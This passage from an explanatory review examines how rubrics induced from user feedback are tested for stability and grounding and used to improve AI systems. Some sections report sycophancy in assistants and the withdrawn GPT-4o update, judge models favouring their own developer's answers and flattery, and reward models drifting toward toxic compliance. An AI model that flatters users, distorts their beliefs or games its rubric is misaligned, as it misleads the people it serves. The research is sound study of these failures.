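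Learning the rule automatically didn't help much either. A decision tree checks one criterion at a time, which suits priorities but not counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 end points to reproduce an exact majority vote of 29 criteria, but only 59 to reproduce a priority rule. Small trees are therefore likely to resemble a priority rule, and with ICAI+ the two gave the same verdict on 95.5% of pairs.

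ICAI+ brought the majority vote almost level with the LLM judge, so a team can use a rule it can inspect and lose little accuracy. But the comparison with ICAI probably overstates the improvement. With DeepSeek V3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median ICAI principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of them. Median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs but about 60% on held-out ones. The original ICAI discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, which would have removed most of these. Narrow principles also leave many pairs with a tie or no votes, and the majority vote then picks answer A, which is correct about half the time on balanced data. Rewriting seemed to help beyond the filtering, since ten rewritten principles reproduced more choices by majority vote than ten that had passed without a rewrite.

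### Whether models read a criterion the same way

To test how consistently models do the annotator's job, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each model's list and had all six models apply them. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time with ICAI (kappa about 0.44) and 73.0% with ICAI+ (about 0.46). The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for ICAI, but the detailed results show that this figure is for ICAI+. When a single model applied the same principles in repeated runs, its votes agreed 80.5% of the time (kappa about 0.61).

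Clifford and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in how they interpret the principles. A model disagreed with another model on 27.8% of votes and with itself on 19.5% when the run was repeated, which supports this conclusion. But a model's disagreement with itself is the bigger problem, because most of the disagreement would remain even if a team never changed models. The runs used temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable.

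Agreement also depends on the choice of model. GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues call the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only about 66% of the time. Among the other five, average agreement was about 75% with ICAI and 77% with ICAI+.

Models also have to agree on whether a principle applies at all. They did so 82.8% of the time with ICAI and 80.9% with ICAI+, but ICAI+ may still have improved agreement, because less agreement would be expected by chance. The principles ICAI selected applied to about 17% of held-out pairs on average, and those ICAI+ selected applied to about 50%. Two annotators that each marked a random 17% of pairs as applicable would agree 72% of the time, mostly on pairs that both marked "not applicable". At 50%, they would agree half the time.

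More precise criteria seem to produce more consistent verdicts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with detailed rubrics, three strong models judged the same responses with kappas between 0.74 and 0.84. One model that graded 30 responses five times had an average kappa of 0.98 between runs. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a criterion about what a piece of code must do leaves less to interpret than "uses clearer and more direct language", one of ICAI's principles.

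*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied criteria that five models wrote from task descriptions, sometimes with example outputs, and then applied themselves, using a framework called GER-Eval. The paper reports strong agreement within each model, but this comes from comparing scores given with and without example ratings in the prompt, not from repeating the same run. Agreement also varied, from 41% to 92%, and the correlation was above 0.8 in only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

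Agreement between models depended heavily on the task. On everyday dialogue, Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was between 0.73 and 0.81 for criteria written by Llama and between 0.39 and 0.78 for those written by GPT-4o. On summaries of biomedical papers, it was between −0.11 and 0.18 for both sets of criteria. Siro and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' specialist knowledge. Another cause could be that most summaries received similar scores, since alpha can then be low even when judges rarely differ by much. GPT-4o's two sets of scores for these summaries matched 92% of the time but had a correlation of only 0.53, which suggests that it gave most summaries the same score.

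Averaging can hide disagreements about single outputs. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judge models ranked 32 writing models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single texts had an average correlation of 0.72.

### Consistent grading does not make criteria repeatable

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had models explore a code repository and write criteria for fixing a given problem in it. They sampled 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by Qwen3-32B, five from each of 20 problems, and had GPT-5 grade a proposed fix against each criterion five times. GPT-5's verdicts varied for 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that stronger models write criteria that are easier to grade consistently. That is plausible, but with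 only 100 criteria per model, the difference could be due to chance.

The low rates show that GPT-5 can apply these criteria consistently. The test kept the criteria fixed, so it didn't measure whether Sonnet or Qwen would write the same ones again. If a judge confirms five times that an itinerary states its prices, the travel team still doesn't know whether a new run would propose a criterion about prices.

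In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and measured both kinds of variation on 100 coding tasks. They first graded four fixes per task five times with the same rubric, then had the model write three separate rubrics for each task.

| | Same rubric, graded again | New rubric for the same task |
|---|---|---|
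| Typical variation in a score from 0 to 1 (standard deviation) | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of the fixes (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Writing a new rubric changed the scores about four times as much as grading again. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.96 means that 98% of pairs of fixes stayed in the same order, while 0.74 means that 87% did. However, the sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating fixes that passed the software tests from those that failed, with average AUCs between 0.818 and 0.842.

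*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of rubrics used as training signals, also found that relying on a single rubric can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 difficult test environments, and in 27 of them the outcome depended on which rubric was used.

These rubrics came from task descriptions and code, not from user feedback. Feedback might make criteria more repeatable because it directs the model to particular complaints, or less repeatable because each run samples different comments or pairs. No one has yet run an experiment like Gerek and colleagues' on a set of user comments.

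### Why different rubrics can explain the same choices

In an example from Clifford and colleagues using PRISM, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived a list of principles from the same training choices. Each model then acted as the judge using its own list, and they reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out choices, respectively. DeepSeek's first ten principles include showing understanding of the user's concern and attending to personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice on cash flow and not mentioning previous recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their accuracy was so similar, so the example shows that different lists can be about equally accurate, but not how often this happens.

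Two equally accurate rubrics can give different verdicts, because accuracy measures only how many choices a rubric reproduces. If each is wrong on 34% of pairs and they share no errors, they disagree on 68% of all pairs. Two rubrics can also give the same verdicts using different criteria. For example, if the itineraries with prices are always the longer ones, one rubric could reward prices and the other length.

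When a rubric is weak, an LLM judge's verdicts can also reflect the model's own preferences. A majority vote avoids this problem, and with it DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. A gap of this size could be chance with 400 test pairs, but it suggests that using LLM judges may have masked a difference between the lists.

A different selection rule can change the rubric even when the candidates and votes stay the same. Clifford and colleagues compared their selection method with ICAI's, which ranks principles by correct minus incorrect votes. The LLM judge's accuracy on held-out pairs differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but ICAI's ranking produced much more repetitive lists. With one model, five of the first ten ICAI+ principles were about giving specific details or concrete examples. That list would lead a reader to think users cared mostly about specifics, although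 both methods used the same user choices.

Xie and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric five times and got nearly equal accuracy each time. This shows that the method reliably produces a working judge, but it does not show that the method finds the same criteria in each run.

A rubric that reproduces choices well is therefore only one of several possible explanations for them. A team can use it to predict which itineraries people will choose without believing that its criteria are people's actual reasons. A criterion that appears in many runs deserves more trust than one that appears once, but repetition doesn't prove that the criterion is correct, because models trained on similar text may repeatedly generate the same plausible reasons.

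### A protocol for testing stability

1. **Prepare a common set of pairs.** The team needs pairs of outputs that it didn't use to derive any criteria. They don't require human choices, because their purpose is to compare criteria with each other. The travel team can therefore generate a few hundred pairs, although it has choices for only 65.

2. **Change the seed.** The team derives criteria several times from exactly the same feedback. It should also apply one of the rubrics several times, to find out how much the verdicts vary when the criteria don't.

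3. **Resample the feedback.** Next, it derives criteria from different samples of the feedback, for example by leaving out a different fifth each time. If some travellers contributed several pairs, it should leave out whole travellers. Otherwise, one person's habits could appear in every sample and look like a stable preference.

4. **Change one model at a time.** The team replaces the discoverer and keeps the annotator and executor, then does the same for the other two jobs. A new setting counts as a new model. When Gerek and colleagues raised their judge's reasoning effort from none to medium, the average scores of 107 out of 400 fixes moved by more than 0.10, although the criteria and the model were the same.

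5. **Match criteria by their verdicts.** One annotator applies the criteria from all runs to the common pairs. Two criteria match if they apply to mostly the same pairs and favour the same answers. Suppose one run proposes "states what each item costs" and another "lets the traveller check the budget". If both apply to 60 of the pairs and agree on 54, they are probably the same criterion in different words. If two versions of "is well organised" both apply to 150 pairs and agree on 80, they share little more than their name.

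6. **Report the whole setup.** This includes the models and their settings, the prompts, what each model could see, how the program selected criteria, the combination rule and what happens in a tie. The team should also state how many runs found each criterion.

Wording is a poor basis for matching criteria. In Siro and colleagues' study, Llama and GPT-4o both wrote a criterion called "relevance" for the dialogues, but agreement between models (alpha) was 0.73 for Llama's version and 0.53 for GPT-4o's. Similarity scores for wording also need a baseline. In *RubricRM* (2026), which generates rubrics for judging images, rubrics generated repeatedly for the same instruction had an average similarity of 0.76 for newly generated images, compared with 0.60 for rubrics for different instructions of the same type.

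Matching criteria by their verdicts also needs a baseline, which is how often an annotator repeats its own votes. If that rate is only 80%, two identical criteria will agree on about 80% of pairs, so requiring 95% agreement would reject genuine matches. The shared pairs also need to include cases where qualities that usually occur together are separated. For example, the travel team can add prices to some itineraries while cutting words elsewhere, so a rule about prices and a rule about length no longer favour the same answers.

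Running the process ten times gives only a rough estimate of how often a criterion would return. If it returns in 8 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%. Additional runs are fairly cheap, though. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the roughly 350,000 model calls behind their published results cost $250 in total.

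## Testing whether the criteria reflect what users value

A method can produce the same rubric in every run and still misidentify what users value. A criterion is grounded only if it can be traced to user feedback, names an attribute that the judge can detect in the outputs, and matches a reason people had for their choices. Developers usually test a rubric by measuring how many held-out choices it predicts, but a criterion can pass that test without meeting any of these conditions.

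### How ungrounded criteria can predict choices

Criteria can predict choices well without being derived from feedback. VibeCheck's scales predicted choices no better than the ten that GPT-4o listed without seeing any answers. Storing the remarks behind each criterion helps trace it to its source, but a model can add content that isn't in the remark, as it did with most of the clauses at the Japanese property company. A stricter check is to shuffle the ratings among the outputs and derive the criteria again. If "leaves time to spare" appears as often with shuffled ratings as with real ones, it didn't come from the travellers' ratings.

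A judge may also respond to something other than the attribute in the criterion. For example, it may mark any itinerary that looks thorough as meeting the criterion "states what each item costs". If travellers like thorough itineraries, the judge's verdicts will predict their choices even when it overlooks missing prices. Evaluators can test for this by comparing the verdicts with labels from people who mark only whether the attribute is present, not which output they prefer. The sample should include poor outputs that have the attribute and good ones that lack it.

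Broad criteria are especially risky because they can fail to distinguish between answers. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen models compare physicians' answers to medical questions with answers that a model had written to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. The Qwen models often decided that both answers met broad criteria such as completeness, which produced many ties. More specific criteria separated the answers better.

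The hardest condition to check is whether the attribute was a reason for the choice, because good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose one itinerary in each of 100 pairs is longer, and in 80 pairs the longer one is also the only one with prices. Travellers choose the one with prices 75% of the time and don't care about length. They then choose the longer itinerary in 60 of those 80 pairs and about 10 of the other 20, so a criterion that favours length correctly predicts 70 of the 100 choices. It will do about as well on held-out pairs, because the same assistant wrote them. ICAI's ranking would give both criteria a net score of 40 (70 − 30 for length and 60 − 20 for prices), so the team can't use it to determine which of the two travellers want.

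### Why annotators rejected answers about sustainability

WIMHF, the method that looks for statistical differences between paired answers, found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points in the Community Alignment dataset. The criterion "Doesn't bring up sustainability" would therefore predict choices well, and a team might conclude that users dislike the subject.

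Movva and colleagues doubt this, partly because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A simpler explanation, suggested by the pairs, is that annotators rejected answers that raised sustainability when nobody had asked about it. The model that wrote the answers often did this because it had been told to make them reflect diverse values. When one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another person wanted to build a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of being online.

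One annotator's comment fits this explanation. The annotator praised an answer about a restaurant in Barcelona for mentioning locally sourced and sustainable ingredients, which are relevant to choosing a restaurant.

Irrelevance probably doesn't fully account for the effect of sustainability, though. The effect also varied with annotators' politics and country by more than chance would explain. Its coefficient averaged −0.28 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about one annotator in ten favoured answers that emphasised sustainability. Some of the effect may therefore reflect people's views on the subject.

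The evidence that users dislike mentions of sustainability because they are irrelevant comes mainly from reading examples. A better check would split the prompts by whether sustainability matters to the request and calculate the change in win rate for each group. If a traveller asks for the lowest-carbon route from Lisbon to Porto, a judge using the criterion "doesn't bring up sustainability" would mark down the best answer. The criterion "raises sustainability only when it is relevant to the request" would fit the same choices and avoid this mistake.

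### Editing one attribute and asking people again

An experiment can separate attributes that usually occur together. The travel team could take itineraries without prices and make two versions of each. One adds prices but cuts words elsewhere to keep the length the same, and the other is longer but still has no prices. Travellers then choose between each version and the original. If they have the tastes described in the earlier example, the version with prices should win about 75% of the time and the longer one about 50%. With 100 choices per comparison, 61 wins would be significant at the 5% level.

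*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of experiment for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one attribute, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. People compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

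Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the results with 2,500 ordinary pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer in an ordinary pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In the edited pairs, the correlation with people's choices was substantially higher for lists, lower for jargon, and about the same for the other three attributes. People therefore do seem to choose answers because of lists, but some of jargon's apparent popularity probably came from other qualities of the answers that contained it. The comparison is loose because the questions and annotators differed and because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, an isolated attribute may be easier to notice.

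It is also hard to change only one attribute. In one example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also added new information, a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which require a model to edit around the phrases that show the attribute, leave any mistakes alone, and return nothing if a small edit won't work. A team could borrow these instructions, although *RewardExplainer* uses them to explain reward models' preferences rather than people's.

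Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five attributes in advance. Nobody appears to have used their design to test a list of induced criteria, although it needs only 300 judgments per criterion.

### Comparing criteria with people's own explanations

An easier check is to compare the criteria with the reasons people give for choosing an answer. Some Community Alignment annotators had written down their reasons, which WIMHF did not use. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features that were active in each pair of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

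This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that they describe people's reasons, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction. If a feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator praised an answer for discussing AI, that counted as a match. The test therefore can't detect a criterion that rewards the opposite of what people want. Active features are also more likely to match than inactive ones, since anyone explaining a choice is likely to mention how the answers differ.

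Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By their median rating, 41 were helpful, meaning that they improved the researchers' understanding of what people prefer and seemed worth exploring. This shows that the list would interest a developer, but the researchers hadn't made the choices and couldn't know the reasons for them.

People may not know why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by naming a cause that seems plausible, and that outside observers make much the same guesses. If so, a model's explanation of a user's choice could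 match the user's own because both sound plausible, even if neither is true.

People's explanations are still useful because they show which standards people are willing to defend. For example, the order of two answers may affect which one people choose, but no user would want a rubric to reward an answer for appearing second. A criterion has the strongest support if people give it as a reason and also respond to it in an editing experiment. If the explanations and the experiment disagree, the experiment better predicts what people will choose, while the explanations are usually a better guide to what they would call a good answer.

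### What users reward and what serves them

People can prefer an answer because of an attribute that is bad for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

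The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how sycophancy can get past a company's tests. OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in the usual evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

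If a team had derived criteria from that A/B test, "agrees with the user" might well have been one of them, and checking it against more held-out choices from the same test would only have confirmed that users preferred agreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measures both how people rate sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. In an experiment with hypothetical conflicts, sycophantic answers raised participants' ratings of quality by 0.63 points and their wish to use the model again by 0.82. They also raised participants' conviction that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34. A rubric drawn from the quality ratings would therefore reward answers that make people less willing to repair their conflicts.

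In the editing experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, participants chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. This seems to contradict the result above, but they were reading flattery addressed to someone else, and some of it was very crude. Agreement is probably more attractive when people think of the conflict as their own. A team that asks outside annotators to check a criterion may therefore miss this effect on the people who use the product.

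Later feedback can correct some of these problems, but not all. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a larger share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, the share was well below average for value judgments and actions but still above average for beliefs, presumably because people who have come to believe something false see no reason to complain. Measuring long-term satisfaction wouldn't reveal that kind of harm.

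### Whose reactions chat logs record

Public chat logs contain far more feedback than most teams could collect, but their users aren't a random sample. WildChat's one million conversations came from people who found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share their conversations (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). The other large log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, and contains little information about its users.

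Praise means different things in the WildChat and LMSYS logs. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of prompts that came before praise, before criticism, and at random points. The prompts before praise were the best of the three groups in WildChat but the worst in LMSYS, where some users praise a model to encourage harmful answers. In both logs, the prompts before praise were also slightly more toxic than random prompts. A team that pooled the logs would treat thanks for a good answer and encouragement to misbehave as the same signal.

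Finding the feedback is another source of error. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. A current model would probably do better, but the task isn't easy for people either, since two of the researchers agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

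Filtering makes the data cleaner but also changes what they represent. *WildReward* (2026) reduces WildChat to about 186,000 cases by excluding messages with no clear reaction. It also counts some neutral messages as praise if they resemble a message with praise within two turns. These rules are reasonable for building a training set, but criteria derived from that set would reflect users who reacted clearly and some whose approval was only inferred.

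### Whether to reject what users reward

One argument for explicit criteria is that they reveal when users reward something harmful. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena can learn to favour toxic answers without anyone noticing, but a developer who reads that refusals lower an answer's win rate by 31 points can decide not to reward compliance.

Movva and colleagues show how much such a decision can affect model scores. They reversed users' choices in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest, then recalculated the scores of 30 models. Sixteen models' scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

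One counterargument is that the new ranking partly reflects the researchers' judgment instead of the users'. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation framework for LLM judges, asks teams to record what their criteria miss and whose values they embed. The paper also points out that agreement with a reference metric covers only one aspect of validity, which should include the consequences of using the scores. By that standard, a rubric that perfectly predicts users' choices could still be poor.

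Both arguments are sound, but the objection to overriding users is much stronger for some criteria than for others. Rejecting "complies with harmful requests" can protect people other than the user. Rejecting "agrees with the user" overrides a reaction that users may later regret. In the GPT-4o case, user feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update, so the company wasn't simply overriding its users. A developer who removes a preference for lists because prose seems more elegant has neither justification. The team should record which criteria it rejects and why, and report results with and without them, so that users and colleagues can see how much of a score depends on the team's judgment.

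### Criteria written by people and by models

A team that distrusts its feedback might have a capable model write the criteria instead. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with human preference labels. Seven models judged the pairs without a rubric, with a model-generated rubric, and with one written by human experts.

| Judge | Human rubric | Model-written rubric | No rubric | Human advantage over model-written, in points |
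|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 38.8% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 57.3% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 40.2% | 26.7 |

The paper's 27% gap is in percentage points. For DeepSeek, the increase from 57.8% to 84.9% is a relative improvement of 47%.

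The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary feedback, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, such as those in which the rejected answer was better formatted or at least 1.5 times as long. This helps explain why, without a rubric, two of the models did worse than guessing. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

In one example of what the model-written rubrics missed, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to identify the missing information and request it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

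More computation didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed below 59% when it generated additional rubrics or revised its own, but reached 75.4% with two human criteria per pair. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts', which Zhang and colleagues call hallucination. That word is too strong, because experts mostly wrote four to six criteria per task while three of the methods averaged 13 to 15, so many sensible additions would have had no expert criterion to match.

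Good criteria also didn't guarantee good verdicts. In one case, a human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. A judge can detect an attribute correctly and still ignore it in the overall verdict, which is another reason to calculate that verdict with a fixed combination rule.

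The experts wrote their rubrics from the instructions alone, without seeing the answers or any feedback. The experiment therefore shows that people can be much better than models at working out what a request requires, but it doesn't show that induced criteria would close the gap.

Human-written rubrics don't always perform best. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics for long answers to scientific questions. Human-written rubrics won 28% of comparisons, rubrics a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and rubrics made with the paper's new method won 70%. Experts may be better at spotting an unstated requirement in a short request than at listing everything a long scientific answer should contain. Dhole found that rubrics Qwen3-14B wrote without help matched human ones poorly, but that showing the model human rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer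 to them.

Results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a newer rubric generator, also uses RubricBench, but counts only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differ by more than 0.10. This leaves 46% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the method. Accuracy on those is weak evidence of how well a method handles the close cases, where a team may most need a good rubric.

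### Using a model's choices in place of users' choices

A team without enough feedback can also have a model choose between answers and derive criteria from its choices. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected choices by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged, then used a method based on WIMHF to find features that predicted the models' choices. Criteria derived from a model's choices would describe features like these.

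The models agreed with people on roughly 70% of the pairs, but had opposite preferences on some features. All three models favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favoured answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling inappropriate requests was active, so differences over safety probably explain part of this gap.

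In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A team that relied on a model's choices instead of users' to avoid rewarding flattery could therefore end up with a rubric that rewards it more.

Agreement was much lower on Reddit questions about academic life and the law, where GPT-5.1 matched users' votes only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have matched 50%. A result this far below chance could come from an error in processing the labels, and someone should rule that out. Differences in taste could also contribute. Wedgwood and colleagues find that GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal academic advice and was more cautious than Reddit users about legal steps such as filing a lawsuit.

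The named features also left out much of what drove the models' choices. The method that produced the most reliably named features, 18, predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.61. A neural network trained directly on those choices reached 0.81, but at most six of the features drawn from it could be named reliably. A readable rubric may therefore describe only part of the judge's preferences, even when the labels come from a model.

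If the travel team must start with a model's choices, it should check the direction of each criterion as soon as users' choices arrive. By the rough rule for WIMHF, detecting a gap of 16 points between the model and its users, as large as some of those on legal advice, would take about 350 pairs in which the criterion applies, and detecting a gap of 4 points would take more than 5,000.

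## Using the criteria to improve a system

A travel team can use its rubric's scores to diagnose problems with its assistant, or it can change the assistant to raise the scores. Mistakes in the rubric matter more when the team optimizes more strongly for higher scores. A developer who reads that 40% of itineraries lack prices can open a few to check, but training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that do so only because of a mistake in the rubric. Diagnosis involves the least optimization, followed in increasing order by revising prompts, revising finished outputs, choosing training data and reinforcement learning.

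### Diagnosing faults

A team can diagnose a system by counting how often its outputs fail each criterion. Zhu and colleagues did this with nine metrics that AutoLibra had derived from users' comments on CoGym, where people work with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip. Experts had earlier sorted the agents' failures into five categories, and each category matched at least one of the metrics.

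Zhu and colleagues find that the failure rates roughly agree, though more closely in some categories than in others. The experts recorded communication failures in 65% of cases, and the closest metric, responsiveness and efficiency, had a failure rate of 75%. They recorded situational awareness failures in 40% of cases, while the matching metric, following instructions, had a failure rate of 24%. If both of these last figures cover all 197 commented records, each has a sampling error of at most 7 points, which is too little to explain the 16-point gap. The metric and the category probably measure different things.

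Rare faults are easy to miss. On Sotopia, the set of acted-out social situations, AutoLibra produced no metric for breaking social rules or damaging relationships. The benchmark's designers had included metrics for both, but these faults seldom come up. A travel rubric could likewise omit a fault that affects one traveller in a hundred, even a serious one such as failing to mention a visa requirement.

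### Revising prompts

Zhu and colleagues also used their metrics to improve a GPT-4o agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, the puzzle game with changeable rules. Two of them worked in rounds, each time collecting 18 records of the agent's play, three on each of six puzzles, with one comment per record. AutoLibra derived metrics from the comments, and the two researchers rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on those metrics, ignoring how many puzzles it solved. They added, for instance, worked examples of how to recognise what wins a puzzle, and the agent's score on that skill rose from 28% to 50%.

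After three rounds, the success rate across all 40 puzzles had risen from 33.3% to 52.7%. (The paper's text gives 25% and 55% instead.) Success also rose on the puzzles that the authors had not worked with, and a Claude model improved similarly. On MiniHack, a harder game, the same procedure raised the success rate from 10% to 25%.

The results table has no margins of error. With 40 puzzles attempted once each, a success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, although repeated attempts would narrow this. The baseline is a bigger problem because it is the same agent with its original prompt. Two researchers who spend three rounds studying failed puzzles would probably improve the prompt even without metrics. A control group given the same records and comments, but no metrics, would show how much the metrics contributed.

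The agent's average score on the metrics rose by 41 points, from 15.8% to 56.7%, about twice as much as its success rate did. The difference isn't necessarily a fault in the metrics, because an agent can get better at parts of a puzzle and still not solve it. But a given rise in rubric scores won't necessarily bring an equal rise in the outcome a team cares about.

Ryan and colleagues used a program to rewrite their agent's prompt. The agent handles airline requests in τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer and an automatic check shows whether the agent completed the task. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks and used AutoMetrics to look for criteria that predicted the check's result. AutoMetrics selected five criteria, then removed two with negative weights. They used the other three as the target for GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model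 studies trial runs and rewrites the prompt.

| Target for the optimiser | Success on 25 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 60% |
| The automatic check itself | 68% ± 11 |
| AutoMetrics criteria | 72% ± 6 |

The figures are averages over five trials, and both optimised prompts had 2,000 trial runs. The improvement from 60% to 72% is statistically significant, but the criteria's lead over the check is only one task out of 25, well within the margins of error. Those margins cover only the variation between repeats of the same 25 tasks, and a different set of tasks could have given different results.

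Ryan and colleagues fitted these criteria to the automatic check. They suggest that human ratings could replace it, but users' ratings are much noisier than a check that passes or fails each run by a fixed rule. When AutoMetrics predicted people's ratings, its Kendall's tau never exceeded 0.39 on the test data. The airline experiment shows that induced criteria can substitute for a goal that developers can already measure, but not that criteria fitted to eighty travellers' ratings would produce better itineraries.

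The LLM judge did at least as well as the check it approximates. This could be chance, or it could be because the judge provides more information. The check returns only a pass or a fail, while the judge also writes out its reasons, which the optimiser can use to decide what to change.

### Revising finished outputs

A team can also have a model use the rubric to revise a text. Yoshida and colleagues started with deliberately poor texts for the six specialist tasks on which they had tested Feedback-to-Rubrics. A model revised each text three times, either without a rubric, with the first rubric learned from comments, or with the final, refined version. Each revised text earned a point for every item it met in the field's reference rubric. The table shows how many points the revisions added.

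| Task | No rubric | First rubric | Final rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.87 ± 0.11 | 4.88 ± 0.18 | 4.95 ± 0.06 |
| Chemistry | 2.92 ± 0.15 | 4.56 ± 0.30 | 4.73 ± 0.36 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.98 ± 0.34 | 2.10 ± 0.26 | 2.08 ± 0.20 |
| Education | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.82 ± 0.24 | 0.78 ± 0.13 |
| Health | 6.29 ± 1.59 | 6.86 ± 1.22 | 8.07 ± 1.27 |
| Materials | 4.53 ± 0.13 | 4.97 ± 0.25 | 5.17 ± 0.20 |
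| Average | 3.41 | 4.03 | 4.30 |

The model achieved about four fifths of the average improvement without any rubric. The learned rubrics clearly helped in biology and chemistry, and probably in materials. Refining them added 0.27 points on average, but three quarters of that came from health, where the gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

In education, the learned rubric nearly tripled the score for predicting reviewers' comments but did not improve revisions. A rubric that captures what reviewers say about a text may not help a model revise it.

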